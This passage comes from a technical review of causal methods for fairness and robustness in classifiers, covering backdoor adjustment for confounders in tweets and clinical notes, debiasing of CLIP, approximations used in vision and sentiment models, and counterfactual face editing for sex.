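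Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat setting A to another value as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. They add that we can call unfairness real only because plausible causal chains lead from race to outcomes. Silva more bluntly calls one version of the objection based on race's many constitutive aspects a "zombie".

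Treating race as shorthand for a bundle of factors helps only if those factors are specified. Changing a student's race from birth would change their schooling and perhaps their knowledge, K, while changing it on the day of the exam would change almost nothing. The law school model lies between these cases. It assumes that race affects grades and exam scores but not knowledge, and it does not specify which real changes would have that effect.

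Another reply takes perceived race as the cause. An experimenter can put different names on otherwise identical job applications and see how employers respond. Kusner and colleagues regard this as an intervention on one aspect of race. They similarly model 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014, using arrows from race to searches, force and arrest to stand for officers' perceptions. The counterfactual is fairly clear in this case, because one can imagine the officer seeing someone else in the same situation.

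Using perceived race as the cause avoids most of the objection, since nobody has to imagine a different life for the applicant. It therefore covers only how employers, officers or classifiers respond to a signal of race, and leaves out race's earlier effects on the person's record. In the law school data, it could account for a professor marking a student down because of perceived race, but not for the effect of twelve years in a worse school on an LSAT score.

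## Tweets and hospital notes: backdoor adjustment with a recorded confounder

Counterfactual fairness depends on a model of how race or sex shaped each person's record. Backdoor adjustment needs only a training set that records the confounder for every text and includes examples of each combination of confounder and label. Landeiro and Culotta adapted the backdoor formula to text classifiers in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016). Their longer paper, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (2018), added more datasets and cases with two confounders.

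In one example, a classifier predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. Because of how the training data was collected, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in it smoke. Among the people the classifier is later used on, 10% of the women and 50% of the men smoke.

The problem shows up with two texts that give no clue to smoking except through the writer's gender. Judging by the wording, the first is 90% likely to be by a woman and the second 10% likely. With equal numbers of men and women, the figures are as follows.

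| | Text typical of women | Text typical of men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted prediction | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Actual smoking rate in use | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The ordinary classifier rates the wrong writer as more likely to smoke. The adjusted classifier gives both writers a probability of 0.70, which is far too high. Adjustment removes gender as a clue but doesn't correct for the fall in the overall smoking rate from 70% to 30%. Landeiro and Culotta held the overall rate constant in their simulated shifts, so their results don't show how adjustment performs when that rate changes.

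### Training with gender, predicting without it

The method has four steps.

1. Turn each text into a list of ones and zeros that records which words occur in it, and append two entries for the confounder, one for each gender.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the words and the gender entries together. Logistic regression gives every entry a weight, adds up the weighted entries and converts the total into a probability. This gives P(y | x, z).
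3. Count how common each gender is in the training data, which gives P(z).
4. For a new text by a writer of unknown gender, compute the probability once as if a woman had written it and once as if a man had, then average the two using P(z).

The averaging in step 4 can move a prediction across the 50% line, but it can't change how two texts rank against each other. In this classifier, gender adds the same amount to the total whatever the words are, so a text with a higher total from its words always gets a higher adjusted probability. Any improvement in the ranking has to come from different word weights, which the classifier learns in training.

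A linear model shows why the weights change. Suppose that, apart from random error,

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z

z = δ₀ + δ₁x

If you leave z out and regress y on x alone, the coefficient of x becomes β₁ + β₂δ₁. Let x be the word "makeup", y the writer's city and z the writer's gender. The word itself doesn't indicate the city, so β₁ is about zero. But if most of the women in the training data live in Los Angeles, "makeup" gets a weight of about β₂δ₁ and counts as evidence for Los Angeles. Including gender in the regression moves that weight from the word to gender.

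The penalty on large weights also matters when thousands of words overlap. Landeiro and Culotta's logistic regression adds the sum of the squared weights to the quantity it minimises, so the weight given to one feature affects the weights of related features. A highly predictive feature can leave weaker ones with smaller weights than they should have, which is called undertraining. For example, an early self-driving system learned to rely on a ditch beside the road and performed poorly on roads without one. Landeiro and Culotta use undertraining deliberately, so that the gender entries account for the association with the label and the weights of gender-typical words shrink.

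They control the strength of the adjustment with v, the value of the gender entry that applies to the writer. To add an amount s to the total, an entry of value v needs a weight of s/v, which incurs a penalty of s²/v². Raising v from 1 to 10 cuts the penalty to a hundredth. The gender entries can then account for the association between gender and city with almost no penalty, so spreading it over the words would reduce the penalty very little.

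The fitted weights are consistent with this account. When 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, setting v = 10 moved the weights of "makeup", "bestie" and "leggings" close to zero, while those of "brooklyn", "dodgers" and "freeway" shrank only a little. Landeiro and Culotta also counted the words that were associated with one city in the full data but with the other city among men and women separately, the same reversal as in the example of the drug that helped both sexes. As the association between gender and city grew stronger, the share of such words rose quickly under the other methods but stayed roughly constant with v = 10.

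### Six thousand Twitter users

For the main experiment, they collected tweets from 6,000 users, divided equally among men and women in New York and Los Angeles. They inferred gender, the recorded confounder, from first names using census data, so it was partly a guess.

They created a confounding shift by choosing which users to include, without altering any labels. Let b be the share of men in a sample who live in New York. They varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in the training data and, separately, in the test data, while keeping the overall proportions of men and of New Yorkers the same in both. When b is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, the association between gender and city reverses.

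They compared adjustment with an ordinary logistic regression and three other methods:

- Subsampling discards training users until all four combinations of gender and city are equally common.
- Matching pairs each user with someone of the same gender from the other city and trains the classifier to tell the two apart.
- Joint prediction estimates city and gender together, then adds up the probabilities for each city.

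Under strong shift, adjustment with v = 10 outperformed logistic regression and matching by about 20 points of accuracy, adjustment with v = 1 by about 15, and joint prediction by up to 30. In one setting it raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. Without any shift, it was about 2 points less accurate than the best method, as one would expect when adjustment discards a clue that still helps prediction.

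Subsampling did as well as the stronger adjustment under strong shift, although it uses no causal formula. Its weakness is that it discards data. In a second test, the classifier judged whether film reviews were positive, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Only 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing the four combinations of sentiment and genre left little to train on, and subsampling scored about ten points lower than the other methods. The practical advantage of adjustment may therefore be mostly that it uses all the data.

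Across the tweet and film-review tests, adjustment with v = 10 beat logistic regression in 19 comparisons, lost in 8 and tied in 5. Each comparison covers one size of shift, and logistic regression did best where training and test data were similar. This tally therefore depends on how many large shifts the experimenters chose to include. Someone who expects little change between training and use would put more weight on the 8 losses.

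Landeiro and Culotta later proposed a way to choose v that makes this judgement explicit. It resamples the training data to simulate many shifts, then picks the v that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for how much the scores vary. The user sets the size of the penalty.

### Changes of government and of topic

The shift in the Canadian parliament data occurred naturally. The task was to classify speakers as Liberal or Conservative from their speeches, and the confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government. The Liberals governed in the 36th parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th. A classifier trained on the earlier parliament can easily learn to label the language of government as Liberal.

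Backdoor adjustment doesn't help if the training data come only from the 36th parliament. The data contain no governing Conservatives and no Liberals in opposition, so P(y | x, z) can't be estimated for those combinations. Landeiro and Culotta added speakers from the 39th parliament a few at a time. With five added speakers, subsampling beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. Adjustment overtook it at 58 speakers and finished about one point ahead.

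The shift was more gradual in tweets by members of the US Congress. Landeiro and Culotta trained a classifier to predict a member's party on tweets from late 2013 and tested it on tweets from 2014 to 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet concerned health care. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. As the correlation between topic and party drifted by up to 0.4, the F1 of logistic regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64. Adjustment raised F1 by about 8 points at that extreme and made almost no difference without a shift. The natural shifts were large enough to matter but much smaller than the injected ones, which reached 1.6 on the same scale.

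### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Adjustment can also reduce accuracy when the chosen variable barely affects the text. On reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses, Landeiro and Culotta predicted whether a review was positive while adjusting for two variables at once. When these were the business's location and whether it sold food, adjustment improved F1 by up to 15% and never lowered it by more than 2%. When the reviewer's gender replaced location, adjustment still helped against shifts in the type of business, but did slightly worse than logistic regression when the link between gender and rating shifted.

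They call this over-adjustment, although in causal inference the term more often refers to adjusting for a mediator. The problem on Yelp was instead that men and women wrote such similar reviews that a classifier trained to recognise the reviewer's gender reached an F1 of only 0.64. In the linear model above, this makes δ₁ close to zero, and so is the bias β₂δ₁ that adjustment is supposed to remove. The added gender entries still correlate with the label in the training data, so the classifier fits an association that is useless after training.

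A sensitive attribute is therefore not automatically a confounder worth adjusting for. Before adjusting, one can check how well the text predicts the attribute. Landeiro and Culotta suggest setting the strength of adjustment for each variable according to its influence on the text, but they did not test this.

### When the confounder must itself be predicted

Few datasets record the gender, age or income of every author. Landeiro and Culotta addressed this in 2017 by training a separate classifier to predict gender and using its output as z. Errors in that output weaken the adjustment. They make the correlation between gender and city look smaller than it is (attenuation bias), so the gender entries get smaller weights and the words keep more of the association. When Landeiro and Culotta deliberately mislabelled 20% of the genders, the standard deviation of F1 across different shifts rose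 from 0.028 to 0.062.

They tried two remedies. The simpler one keeps only users whose predicted gender is fairly certain, but at a threshold of 90% confidence it discarded about half of the training data. The other, correlation matching, first estimates how large the true correlation must be:

r = r′ √(1 + V_e / V_z)

Here r′ is the correlation between the label and predicted gender, V_e is the variance of the gender classifier's errors, and V_z is the estimated variance of gender. The method then changes predicted genders one by one as long as each change brings the observed correlation closer to the estimate r.

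With a gender classifier whose F1 was 0.784, correlation matching improved location prediction by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, nearly matching adjustment with the original genders. It also reduced the standard deviation of F1 from 0.064 to 0.021. With a gender classifier whose F1 was only 0.557, correlation matching increased the standard deviation from 0.072, when the classifier's errors were left uncorrected, to 0.124.

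On the harder task of predicting who smokes, correlation matching and adjustment with the original genders both scored about 5 points below the best method when there was no shift. The 2-point accuracy loss on the location task therefore does not hold for every task.

Another drawback of correlation matching is that it changes a person's predicted gender partly based on that person's label. The adjusted genders may be good enough for training, but comparing error rates between the resulting groups would be misleading, because the groups already depend on the label.

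### Notes from two hospitals

Medical researchers often pool records from several institutions to get enough data. If the institutions differ both in how staff write and in how many positive cases they contribute, a classifier can learn to recognise the institution instead of the condition. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) call this problem confounding by provenance, and they applied Landeiro and Culotta's method to it in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*.

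Their data were 4,405 passages on patients' social history, which four medical students had annotated for signs of drug abuse. Of these, 2,528 came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and 1,877 from intensive-care discharge notes in the MIMIC-III database. Annotators found drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington passages and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III passages. Ding and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the notes were sampled, so a classifier that relied on it would have learned about the dataset rather than the patients.

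They trained on 2,000 passages, with positive rates of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, and tested on samples with other ratios between the two rates. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which equals 1 if a classifier ranks every positive passage above every negative one. They compared the usual representation of the text, a list of the words present, with that of Sentence-BERT, a neural network that turns a passage into 384 numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The table gives the difference in AUPRC between adjusted and ordinary logistic regression.

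| Representation | More positives from Washington than in training | More positives from MIMIC than in training |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.02 to +0.04 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.01 to −0.02 | +0.04 to +0.06 at the extreme |

Adjustment thus helped only when the shift went in one direction. Ding and colleagues don't explain why, but the smoking example suggests a reason. Washington already had the higher positive rate in training. If its share of the positives grows further, signs that a note comes from Washington predict a positive label even better, and a classifier that uses them becomes more accurate. A confounding shift hurts the ordinary classifier only when it weakens or reverses the association the classifier learned.

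Adjustment therefore works with both word lists and Sentence-BERT, but less completely with Sentence-BERT. When the notes came equally from the two sources, the adjusted AUPRC ranged from 0.90 to 0.94 with words and from 0.87 to 0.93 with Sentence-BERT. Sentence-BERT has the larger gain in the table because its performance had fallen so far without adjustment.

In a second paper from the same year, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, the group added embeddings from Llama 2, Meta's large language model, and a second task, hate speech detection. They plotted AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' positive rates, where a flatter line means a more robust classifier. In one setting, adjustment reduced the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005. For Llama 2 the change was fairly small. Before adjustment,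 its line was only slightly flatter than the line for the word lists (a slope of 0.012 against 0.016 in one setting), so pretraining on huge amounts of text gave little protection against the shift in provenance. The word lists gained more from adjustment than either kind of embedding, although the embeddings gave clearly better predictions overall on hate speech.

A likely reason is that each word has its own weight, so training can shrink the weight for "makeup" without changing the one for "brooklyn". In an embedding, a hospital's style may be spread over the same numbers that encode the medical content. Ding and colleagues suspect that logistic regression is too simple a classifier for such representations.

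In both papers, the neural network stayed fixed and the adjustment applied only to the logistic regression on top of it, so the confounder was not removed from inside the deep model. Ding and colleagues left adjustment during the network's training to future work. Vision researchers have attempted it, using learned averages in place of a recorded confounder.

The group has since moved towards other methods. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected nineteen algorithms, including backdoor adjustment, in a library that simulates shifts of any chosen size. They compared the algorithms and concluded that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. This agrees with subsampling's good results on Twitter data ten years earlier.

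### From robustness to bias

None of these adjustment experiments reports whether the classifier treats women and men differently. Landeiro and Culotta say their goal is robustness, not fairness, and that they draw no causal conclusions. In 2016 they wrote that they did not want to optimise fairness because they would expect health, for example, to vary between demographic groups. Ding and colleagues suggest that their method could stop a classifier from using an ethnic group's dialect as a spurious clue, but they tested it only with the source of the text as the confounder.

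Still, their shift experiments contain some indirect evidence about bias. Take a trained location classifier and a test sample that is half men and half New Yorkers, and count "New York" as the positive label. If b is again the share of men who live in New York, then 1 − b is the share of women who do. Changing b alters how many people fall into each combination of gender and city, but not how often the classifier is right within each. It follows that

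change in accuracy per unit of b = ½ [(TPR_men − TPR_women) + (FPR_men − FPR_women)]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If accuracy falls by 24 points as b goes from 0.9 to 0.1, the two gaps must add up to 60 points. The classifier might, for example, label men as New Yorkers 30 points more often than women, both among actual New Yorkers and among actual Angelenos. A steep loss of accuracy under this kind of shift therefore proves that error rates differ by gender.

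The reverse does not hold, because stable accuracy rules out one pattern of unequal errors but not another. If the true positive rate is 10 points higher for men and the false positive rate is 10 points lower, the gaps cancel and accuracy stays the same at every b. The classifier is still wrong more often about women in both cities.

Tan and colleagues derive a stricter condition for robustness. For a yes-or-no prediction, it amounts to equalized odds between the groups defined by the confounder. A classifier that satisfied it would be robust to these shifts and fair by that measure. But backdoor adjustment doesn't enforce the condition, because gender still influences the prediction through the text.

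In *When Prompts Interact* (2026), Sheng, Tan and colleagues subtract a learned representation of the confounder from the trainable prompt that steers a language model. The subtraction improved robustness on five datasets, including the drug-abuse notes, but they warn that such gains do not guarantee fairness in deployment.

The group did measure unfairness directly in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025). Sheng, Ding and colleagues trained one copy of BERT, a language model, to detect dementia from transcripts of elderly people describing a picture, and another to predict gender, the confounder. They then found the weights that changed most in both copies and set those weights to zero in the dementia model.

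In one test, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data, and the ratio was reversed in the test data. The unmodified model's false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.23. Masking 10% of the weights reduced the gap to 0.03, while AUPRC fell from 0.83 to 0.80. This test evaluated weight masking, not backdoor adjustment, and used transcripts from only 290 people, with many transcripts repeated to produce the required ratios.

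## Face images: backdoor adjustment inside vision models

Landeiro and Culotta's adjustment needs training data that record the confounder, but few image collections record it. Vision researchers have therefore looked for a substitute in the network's own features. Pang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) try this in *CABIN* with CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP is trained to place an image's embedding close to its caption's. In zero-shot classification, which requires no further training, you compare a photo's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse" and pick the closest.

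### CABIN's graph and its text-to-image mapper

Pang and colleagues draw the graph X ← A → Ŷ, with another arrow from X to Ŷ. X is the image, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and A is a sensitive attribute such as gender, race or age. The arrow from A to Ŷ is doubtful. Stereotypes in the training captions may well have shaped CLIP's weights, but those weights are fixed by the time the model sees a new photo. A person's gender can then affect the prediction only through the picture, along A → X → Ŷ, so there is no backdoor path to block.

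The method has four steps.

1. Train a mapper, a small neural network that converts a caption's embedding into the embedding of a matching image. Pang and colleagues used 10 million captioned images. The training loss penalises the distance between the mapped caption and its image, and adds a penalty when an unrelated caption comes almost as close.
2. Give the mapper two captions that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse". The difference between the two outputs, Δ, estimates how gender changes an image embedding.
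3. Subtract from each image embedding its component in the direction of Δ.
4. Compute the prediction for each value of the attribute, then average using P(a), the frequency of each value in the test data.

The last step has no effect. In Pang and colleagues' formula for P(ŷ | x̃, a), where x̃ is the embedding after step 3, the right-hand side does not contain a. Every term in the average is therefore the same, and

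Σ_a P(ŷ | x̃, a) P(a) = P(ŷ | x̃)

Any reduction in bias must come from step 3. Pang and colleagues include that step because they believe backdoor adjustment requires the image and the attribute to be independent. But *Chest X-ray Image Classification* (2023) explains that this independence is a result of the intervention. If the two were already independent, P(z | x) would equal P(z) and no adjustment would be needed.

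CABIN therefore weakens the forward path A → X → Ŷ, which backdoor adjustment leaves in place. Weakening this path may be more useful for fairness, but it depends on Δ capturing the attribute. *BendVLM* (2024) criticises methods that assume one linear direction can account for the attribute in every input. *ViD* (2026) also describes a change to the forward computation as blocking a backdoor path. It suppresses attention between the model's visual and language parts and does not average over a recorded confounder.

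### More even confidence at little cost

Pang and colleagues measure bias by skew, defined as log(f/f′), where f is a group's share of all images and f′ is its share of the images the model is confident about. The model counts as confident if the closest caption has a similarity of at least 0.5. Skew is zero for every group if the model is confident equally often about each. Positive skew means that a group is underrepresented among the confident predictions, although Pang and colleagues describe it as favouring the group.

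The table shows results for one version of CLIP, with two earlier debiasing methods for comparison. The skew figures are for FACET, a set of photos of people.

| | CLIP | DeAR | SFID | CABIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest skew, gender | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Largest skew, race | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Largest skew, age | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy on FACET (%) | 52.19 | 51.41 | 51.55 | 51.80 |
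| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 58.92 | 57.86 | 58.72 | 58.56 |

With natural logarithms, a skew of 0.35 means the two shares differ by a factor of 1.42, and 0.13 means a factor of 1.14. CABIN did not always perform best. On Flickr30K, for example, its gender skew was 0.22, compared with 0.18 for SFID. CABIN lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 points on both classification datasets, which is within the variation between runs.

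Skew doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. A model could be equally confident about men and women while labelling every female doctor a nurse. The results therefore show that CABIN evens out CLIP's confidence, but not that gender has stopped influencing which label it assigns.

### Stored averages in place of a confounder

Other vision models do average over a confounder, but one that nobody recorded, often the context of an object. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) gives the example of a model that links the features of a chair to tables because the two often appear together. In place of the missing records, these models usually use a stored set of vectors u₁, …, u_m, each the average of the network's features for one class or context. *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used such a set for classifiers that learn from a handful of examples. One of these classifiers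 had seen dogs mostly on yellow grass and then mistook lions on yellow grass for dogs.

With stored vectors, the backdoor formula becomes

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_i P(y | x, u_i) P(u_i)

This takes one run of the network per vector. To get by with a single run, researchers move the average inside the network:

P(y | do(x)) ≈ P(y | x, Σ_i P(u_i) u_i)

They call this the normalised weighted geometric mean (NWGM) approximation, and it involves two changes. A network computes scores and then converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The first change averages the scores instead of the probabilities. The second averages the vectors before the network computes any scores, which gives the same result as averaging the scores only if the scores are linear in u.

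The first change alone can alter the prediction. In the earlier text example, the label had a probability of 0.9 for one gender and 0.5 for the other, giving an adjusted prediction of 0.70. Averaging the corresponding log-odds, 2.20 and 0, gives 1.10, which converts back to a probability of 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.5, the exact average is 0.745 and the approximation gives 0.91. The approximation tends to be least accurate when the confounder has a large effect, which is when adjustment is most important.

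### SENTA and DINER

The equations are especially clear in two text models that predict a review's sentiment towards one aspect of a product or business. In "The pizza is good and waiters are friendly", changing "friendly" to "unfriendly" should not affect the prediction for the pizza, but it often does.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, first train an ordinary classifier, which they call the confounding model. Their method, SENTA, then uses its output in a second classifier:

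Σ_i P(y | x, c_i) P(c_i) ⇒ P(y | x ⊕ (1/m) Σ_i P(c_i | x) x̄_i)

Here x̄_i is the average feature vector of class c_i, m is the number of classes, and ⊕ appends one vector to the other. The right side replaces P(c_i) with P(c_i | x)/m. If 60% of all reviews are positive, the backdoor formula gives the positive class a weight of 0.6 for every review. SENTA gives it a weight of 0.9/m for a review to which the first model assigns a 90% probability of being positive, and 0.1/m for one to which it assigns 10%.

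Yue and colleagues had used the same expression for images and gave a justification for it. They take 1/m as the required P(c_i) and treat P(c_i | x) x̄_i as a separate variable that depends on both the image and the class, which is consistent with their graph. But 1/m is a constant, so the next layer can cancel it by using larger weights. This leaves an average weighted by P(c_i | x), the same weighting as in the ordinary prediction that adjustment is meant to replace.

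SENTA has a further problem because its classes are the labels themselves (positive, negative and neutral). Conditioning on c_i fixes the review's label, so P(y | x, c_i) can only be 0 or 1. Taken literally, the exact formula would return each label's overall frequency, regardless of the review's content.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DINER*, store one vector u_n per aspect, such as food or service, by averaging the features of reviews that mention it. For a review with features r, the context is

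C = Σ_n P(u_n | r) u_n

The weights again depend on the input. DINER uses this context differently, however, starting from an exact rearrangement of the backdoor formula:

P(y | do(r)) = Σ_c P(y, r | c) P(c) / P(r | c)

Wu and colleagues then drop the sum, since each review in the data comes with only one context, and replace the probability P(r | c) with a product of vector lengths. The resulting score is

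(τ/K) Σ_k w_kᵀ/(‖w_k‖ + ε) · (r_k/‖r_k‖ − q_k/‖q_k‖)

where k runs over K slices of each vector, w_k holds learned weights, τ and ε are constants, and q combines the review with its context C. DINER thus subtracts an estimate of the context's contribution from the score, an operation closer to removing the effect of biased words than to averaging over a confounder.

SENTA and DINER both improved accuracy on reviews altered to test robustness. With BERT, SENTA raised accuracy from 63.71% to 67.23% on laptop reviews and from 73.37% to 77.30% on restaurant reviews, without losing accuracy on the original reviews. With a version of BERT trained further on reviews, it raised accuracy by 2.3 points on laptop reviews but not on restaurant reviews. DINER improved on RoBERTa, a similar model, by 1.6 points for laptops and 3.2 for restaurants.

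Wu and colleagues also tried the NWGM approximation within DINER and concluded that their own was more precise. Accuracy with the two approximations differed by only 0.06 points on the laptop data and 0.17 on the restaurant data, and even a larger difference would not show which was closer to the backdoor formula. Neither paper measures the influence of a sensitive attribute.

### When the approximation still estimates the formula

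Weights that depend on x are common in vision models too. *Empowering Vision Transformers with Multi-Scale Causal Intervention for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2025) weights each stored vector by its interaction with the image's features, and *Causality is all you need* (2023) computes the averages with an attention layer that takes x as input. By contrast, *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025) uses frequencies in the training data as weights, and *Improving Weakly Supervised Sound Event Detection with Causal Intervention* (2023) weights every class equally.

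Even with correct weights, backdoor adjustment fails if the network never learns P(y | x, z). When a network computes its stored average from x, its output is still a function of x alone, so training on ordinary labelled data pushes that output towards P(y | x), including the confounding. A fixed average doesn't help either, because a vector that is the same for every example acts as a constant. Landeiro and Culotta avoid the problem by including each writer's own gender in training and averaging over gender only at prediction time.

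A single run can therefore estimate Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z) when four conditions hold:

- During training, the network receives each example's own value of z.
- At prediction time, the weights are P(z), the same for every x.
- The scores are roughly linear in z, and z has only a moderate effect on the probabilities.
- z satisfies the backdoor criterion. A context that the network infers from x does not, because it is a descendant of X.

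SENTA and DINER fail the second condition, so their gains are not evidence that backdoor adjustment works. The extra features or a regularising effect could explain them equally well. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) found that front-door adjustment, which uses a mediator and does not require the confounder to be observed, worked better than the approximation.

*Benign Shortcut for Debiasing* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023) comes much closer to meeting the conditions. It uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with gender labels. During training, it appends a vector of zeros to the image features for one gender and a vector of ones for the other. At prediction time, every image gets a vector of 0.5s, which is the correct average if the genders are equally common.

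For recognising blond hair, accuracy rose from 78.77% to 91.53% and Zhang and colleagues' measure of gender bias fell from 40.82% to 10.09%. For predicting whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, bias barely fell, from 26.24% to 24.06%. Switching the appended vector changed the output by 0.26 on average for hair but only 0.01 for attractiveness. The second network evidently still inferred gender from the face, much as gender-typical words can keep their weight in a text classifier. They therefore added a training step that makes the network rely more on the appended vector.

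### Editing the face instead

A more direct way to test a classifier is to change the attribute in the photo and see whether the prediction changes. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026, first presented in 2024), Jung, Yu and colleagues did this for sex, by which they mean its visible characteristics. They took photos from the face collections CelebA and LFW and used InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to turn women into men and men into women.

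This produced 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from LFW. Five people judged each pair by ten features, including facial hair, jawline and hairline. Jung and colleagues kept only the pairs that at least three of the five people accepted, which left 230 from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other people then checked these pairs and found that sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. On average, blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of cases for CelebA and 93.8% for LFW.

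Jung and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. One method adds edited photos to the training data. Another, counterfactual pairing, penalises the network for representing a photo and its edited version differently. Their counterfactual gap is the percentage of such pairs for which the predicted class changes. Their equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label receive a given prediction. All figures are percentages.

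| Classifier | Accuracy, CelebA | Counterfactual gap, CelebA | Equalized-odds gap, CelebA | Accuracy, LFW | Counterfactual gap, LFW | Equalized-odds gap, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited photos added | 95.41 | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

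Pairing reduced the counterfactual gap by three quarters on CelebA and by half on LFW. The equalized-odds gap was slightly larger on both datasets, but the increases are within the variation between training runs. Text classifiers show a similar conflict between the two kinds of measure.

### Hair length and the equalized-odds gap

Jung and colleagues explain the result with a third attribute, G, that is correlated with sex but not caused by it. Their example is hair length. Let X_Y be the part of the image that shows the label, here hair colour, and X_G the part that shows hair length. A counterfactually fair classifier may use both, since changing a person's sex in this graph changes neither. For such a classifier, they prove that

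|P(ŷ | A=0, y) − P(ŷ | A=1, y)| ≤ Σ_{x_Y} P(x_Y | y) max |P(ŷ | x_Y, x_G) − P(ŷ | x_Y, x_G′)|

The left side is the difference between the sexes among people with the same true label. The right side is the largest average change in the prediction when only hair length changes, with the maximum taken over all pairs of values x_G and x_G′. The proof assumes that among people with the same label, X_Y is independent of sex and hair length, so the groups differ only in their mix of hair lengths.

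Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 60% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the classifier recognises 84% of the blond women and 63% of the blond men. The counterfactual gap is zero, while the equalized-odds gap is at least 21 points. Under the theorem, the difference can be at most 30 points here, which would occur if all the women had long hair and all the men had short hair. If the classifier ignored hair length, the difference would be zero.

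Anthis and Veitch's link between counterfactual fairness and equalized odds requires that no backdoor path connect the sensitive attribute and the input, but in photographs, hair length creates such a path.

To check the explanation, Jung and colleagues changed the hair length in 160 CelebA photos. The ordinary classifier changed its prediction for 15.3% of the photos, and the classifier trained with pairing did so for 20.4%. They suggest that a network that can no longer use one easy clue relies more on another. They also made synthetic images in which two kinds of visual distortion stood in for sex and hair length. As they strengthened the correlation between the two, the equalized-odds gap of the classifier trained with pairing grew.

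Jung and colleagues use distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the ordinary one. For both photos in a pair, the new network has to match the average of the ordinary network's two representations. On CelebA, this cut the equalized-odds gap from 47.10% to 13.23% and reduced accuracy by about 2.5 points. For most methods in the comparison, they considered only settings that kept at least 98% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy on validation data, which partly explains why the accuracy losses look small.

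Reweighting the training examples, a much simpler method, was 95.16% accurate on CelebA, with a counterfactual gap of 5.50% and an equalized-odds gap of 24.21%. Jung and colleagues conclude that methods designed for group fairness hardly affect the counterfactual gap. That fits the LFW results, where reweighting left the gap at about 18%, but on CelebA reweighting nearly halved the gap.

### What else an edit changes

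Editing a face to change its sex always changes something else too. InstructPix2Pix tends to remove makeup when it turns a woman into a man. Jung and colleagues told the annotators to allow for this, because rejecting those pairs would have excluded many photos. A classifier can therefore appear to respond to sex when its prediction changed because of the makeup. InstructPix2Pix also failed more often on CelebA's photos of men, with 80% of those edits rejected compared with 57% for women. As a result, about two thirds of the remaining CelebA pairs start from a photo of a woman.

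Which features an edit should leave unchanged is also a causal question. The annotators checked that hair colour had not changed, but most blond people in CelebA are women. If that is partly because women are more likely to dye their hair, hair colour is a descendant of sex, and some of the people pictured would have had different hair as the other sex. An edited photo, like a biography with its pronouns swapped, shows only how the classifier responds to the edit.

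Editing errors can raise or lower the counterfactual gap. If 4% of the edits accidentally changed hair colour, a perfect classifier would change its prediction for those pairs and have a gap of 4%, higher than the 2.53% measured for pairing. An edit that fails to change sex lowers the gap, because the classifier has no change in sex to respond to. The sample is also small, at 230 pairs, so the difference between pairing's 2.53% and distillation's 4.44% is about four pairs.

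The same editor, with the same instructions, also produced the training pairs for both methods, so some of the improvement may come from learning to ignore the traces the editor typically leaves. When Jung and colleagues made 60% of the training pairs faulty on the synthetic images, distillation's counterfactual gap stayed at about 3%, but its equalized-odds gap rose from 7.30% to 14.94%.

A classifier can also have a small counterfactual gap but poor accuracy. The one trained with pairing classified 75.21% of the edited CelebA photos correctly. Since its prediction changed for 2.53% of the pairs, it was right about at most 77.74% of the originals. Its accuracy on the full CelebA test set was 94.10%, but the photos chosen for editing included equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women, so rare combinations such as blond men counted for more.

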